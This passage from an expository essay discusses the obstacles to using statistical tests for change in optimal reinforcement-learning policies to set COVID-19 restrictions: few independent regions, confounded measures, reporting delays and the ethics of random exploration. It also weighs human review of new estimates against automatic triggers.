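
Li and colleagues cite COVID-19 as a reason to test for change, since vaccines made it possible to ease lockdowns, while waning protection and new variants favored tightening them. They tried their method only on simulations and the Intern Health Study, and nobody appears to have published an application to an epidemic. The German analyses come closest, but they look for changes in transmission rather than in the optimal Q-function.

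The most basic obstacle is the small number of independent histories. People in an epidemic infect one another and live under the same restrictions, so a policy that chooses restrictions has regions as its subjects, although Li and colleagues list infectious disease control among the fields with many subjects. Wan and colleagues' six cities provide about 100 weekly decisions and England provides 30, compared with about 40,000 intern-weeks in the Intern Health Study. A growing epidemic also violates the test's assumption that the influence of the starting state fades, because if one region starts with twice as many cases as another, the difference in cases grows with every generation of infections.

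Pooling more regions would add data, but regions differ in behaviour, testing and the dates of their changes. The different dates could be useful. If a variant reached one region a month before it reached a similar region under the same restrictions, that month's data from the second region would show what to expect without the variant.

Restrictions also coincide with other changes. In March 2020, Germans saw news reports from Bergamo, an Italian city with a severe outbreak, heard the chancellor appeal for social distancing, and began to work from home. Küchenhoff and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to quantify the effect of any single measure. A test for change has to compare the same action before and after a date, but a government may have used each level of restriction only once in a short record.

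Reporting delays reduce the data available after a change. Six weeks after a variant takes over, a two-week delay leaves about four weeks of informative reports, or four weekly decisions per region.

Epidemic control seldom allows random exploration, the usual remedy when a policy always takes the same action. Wan and colleagues consider only policies without randomization because assigning restrictions at random may not be feasible. Chen and Zilka call trial-and-error learning on whole populations unethical. Eva could explore because testing a few extra travellers puts nobody at risk.

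### Human review and automatic triggers

People should review each new estimate before a policy changes, because a jump in reported cases can come from more testing, a holiday or a variant, and local knowledge helps to tell these apart. Dehning and colleagues write that adapting their model to another country requires experts who know the local situation. Laboratories that sequence virus samples can identify a new variant directly, which no statistical test on case counts can do.

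Choosing the goal also requires human judgement. How many infections justify closing schools for a week is a political question, and the rewards in these studies reflect rough answers to it. Kompella and colleagues call their scale of economic costs arbitrary. Wan and colleagues suggest presenting the options to a committee or to citizens for a vote.

The argument for automatic triggers is that they allow a faster response. In simulations by Dehning and colleagues, moving a strict intervention by five days changed total cases more than threefold. Officials who debate every estimate add to a delay already two weeks long. Publishing a threshold in advance also lets hospitals and businesses prepare, and lets the public check whether the government has followed it. But a fixed trigger becomes outdated like any other rule, as the eightfold error in the intensive-care example shows.

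A government could automate the estimation and the alarm but leave the decision to people, with a temporary precaution that takes effect if they miss a deadline. The threshold for this precaution could reasonably be low, because officials can lift it later but cannot undo infections. In the simulated town of Kompella and colleagues, weekly decisions scored only slightly lower than daily ones, so reviewing weekly loses little while the virus stays the same. But under the variant in the example, infections would grow by a factor of 2.6 during each week of waiting.
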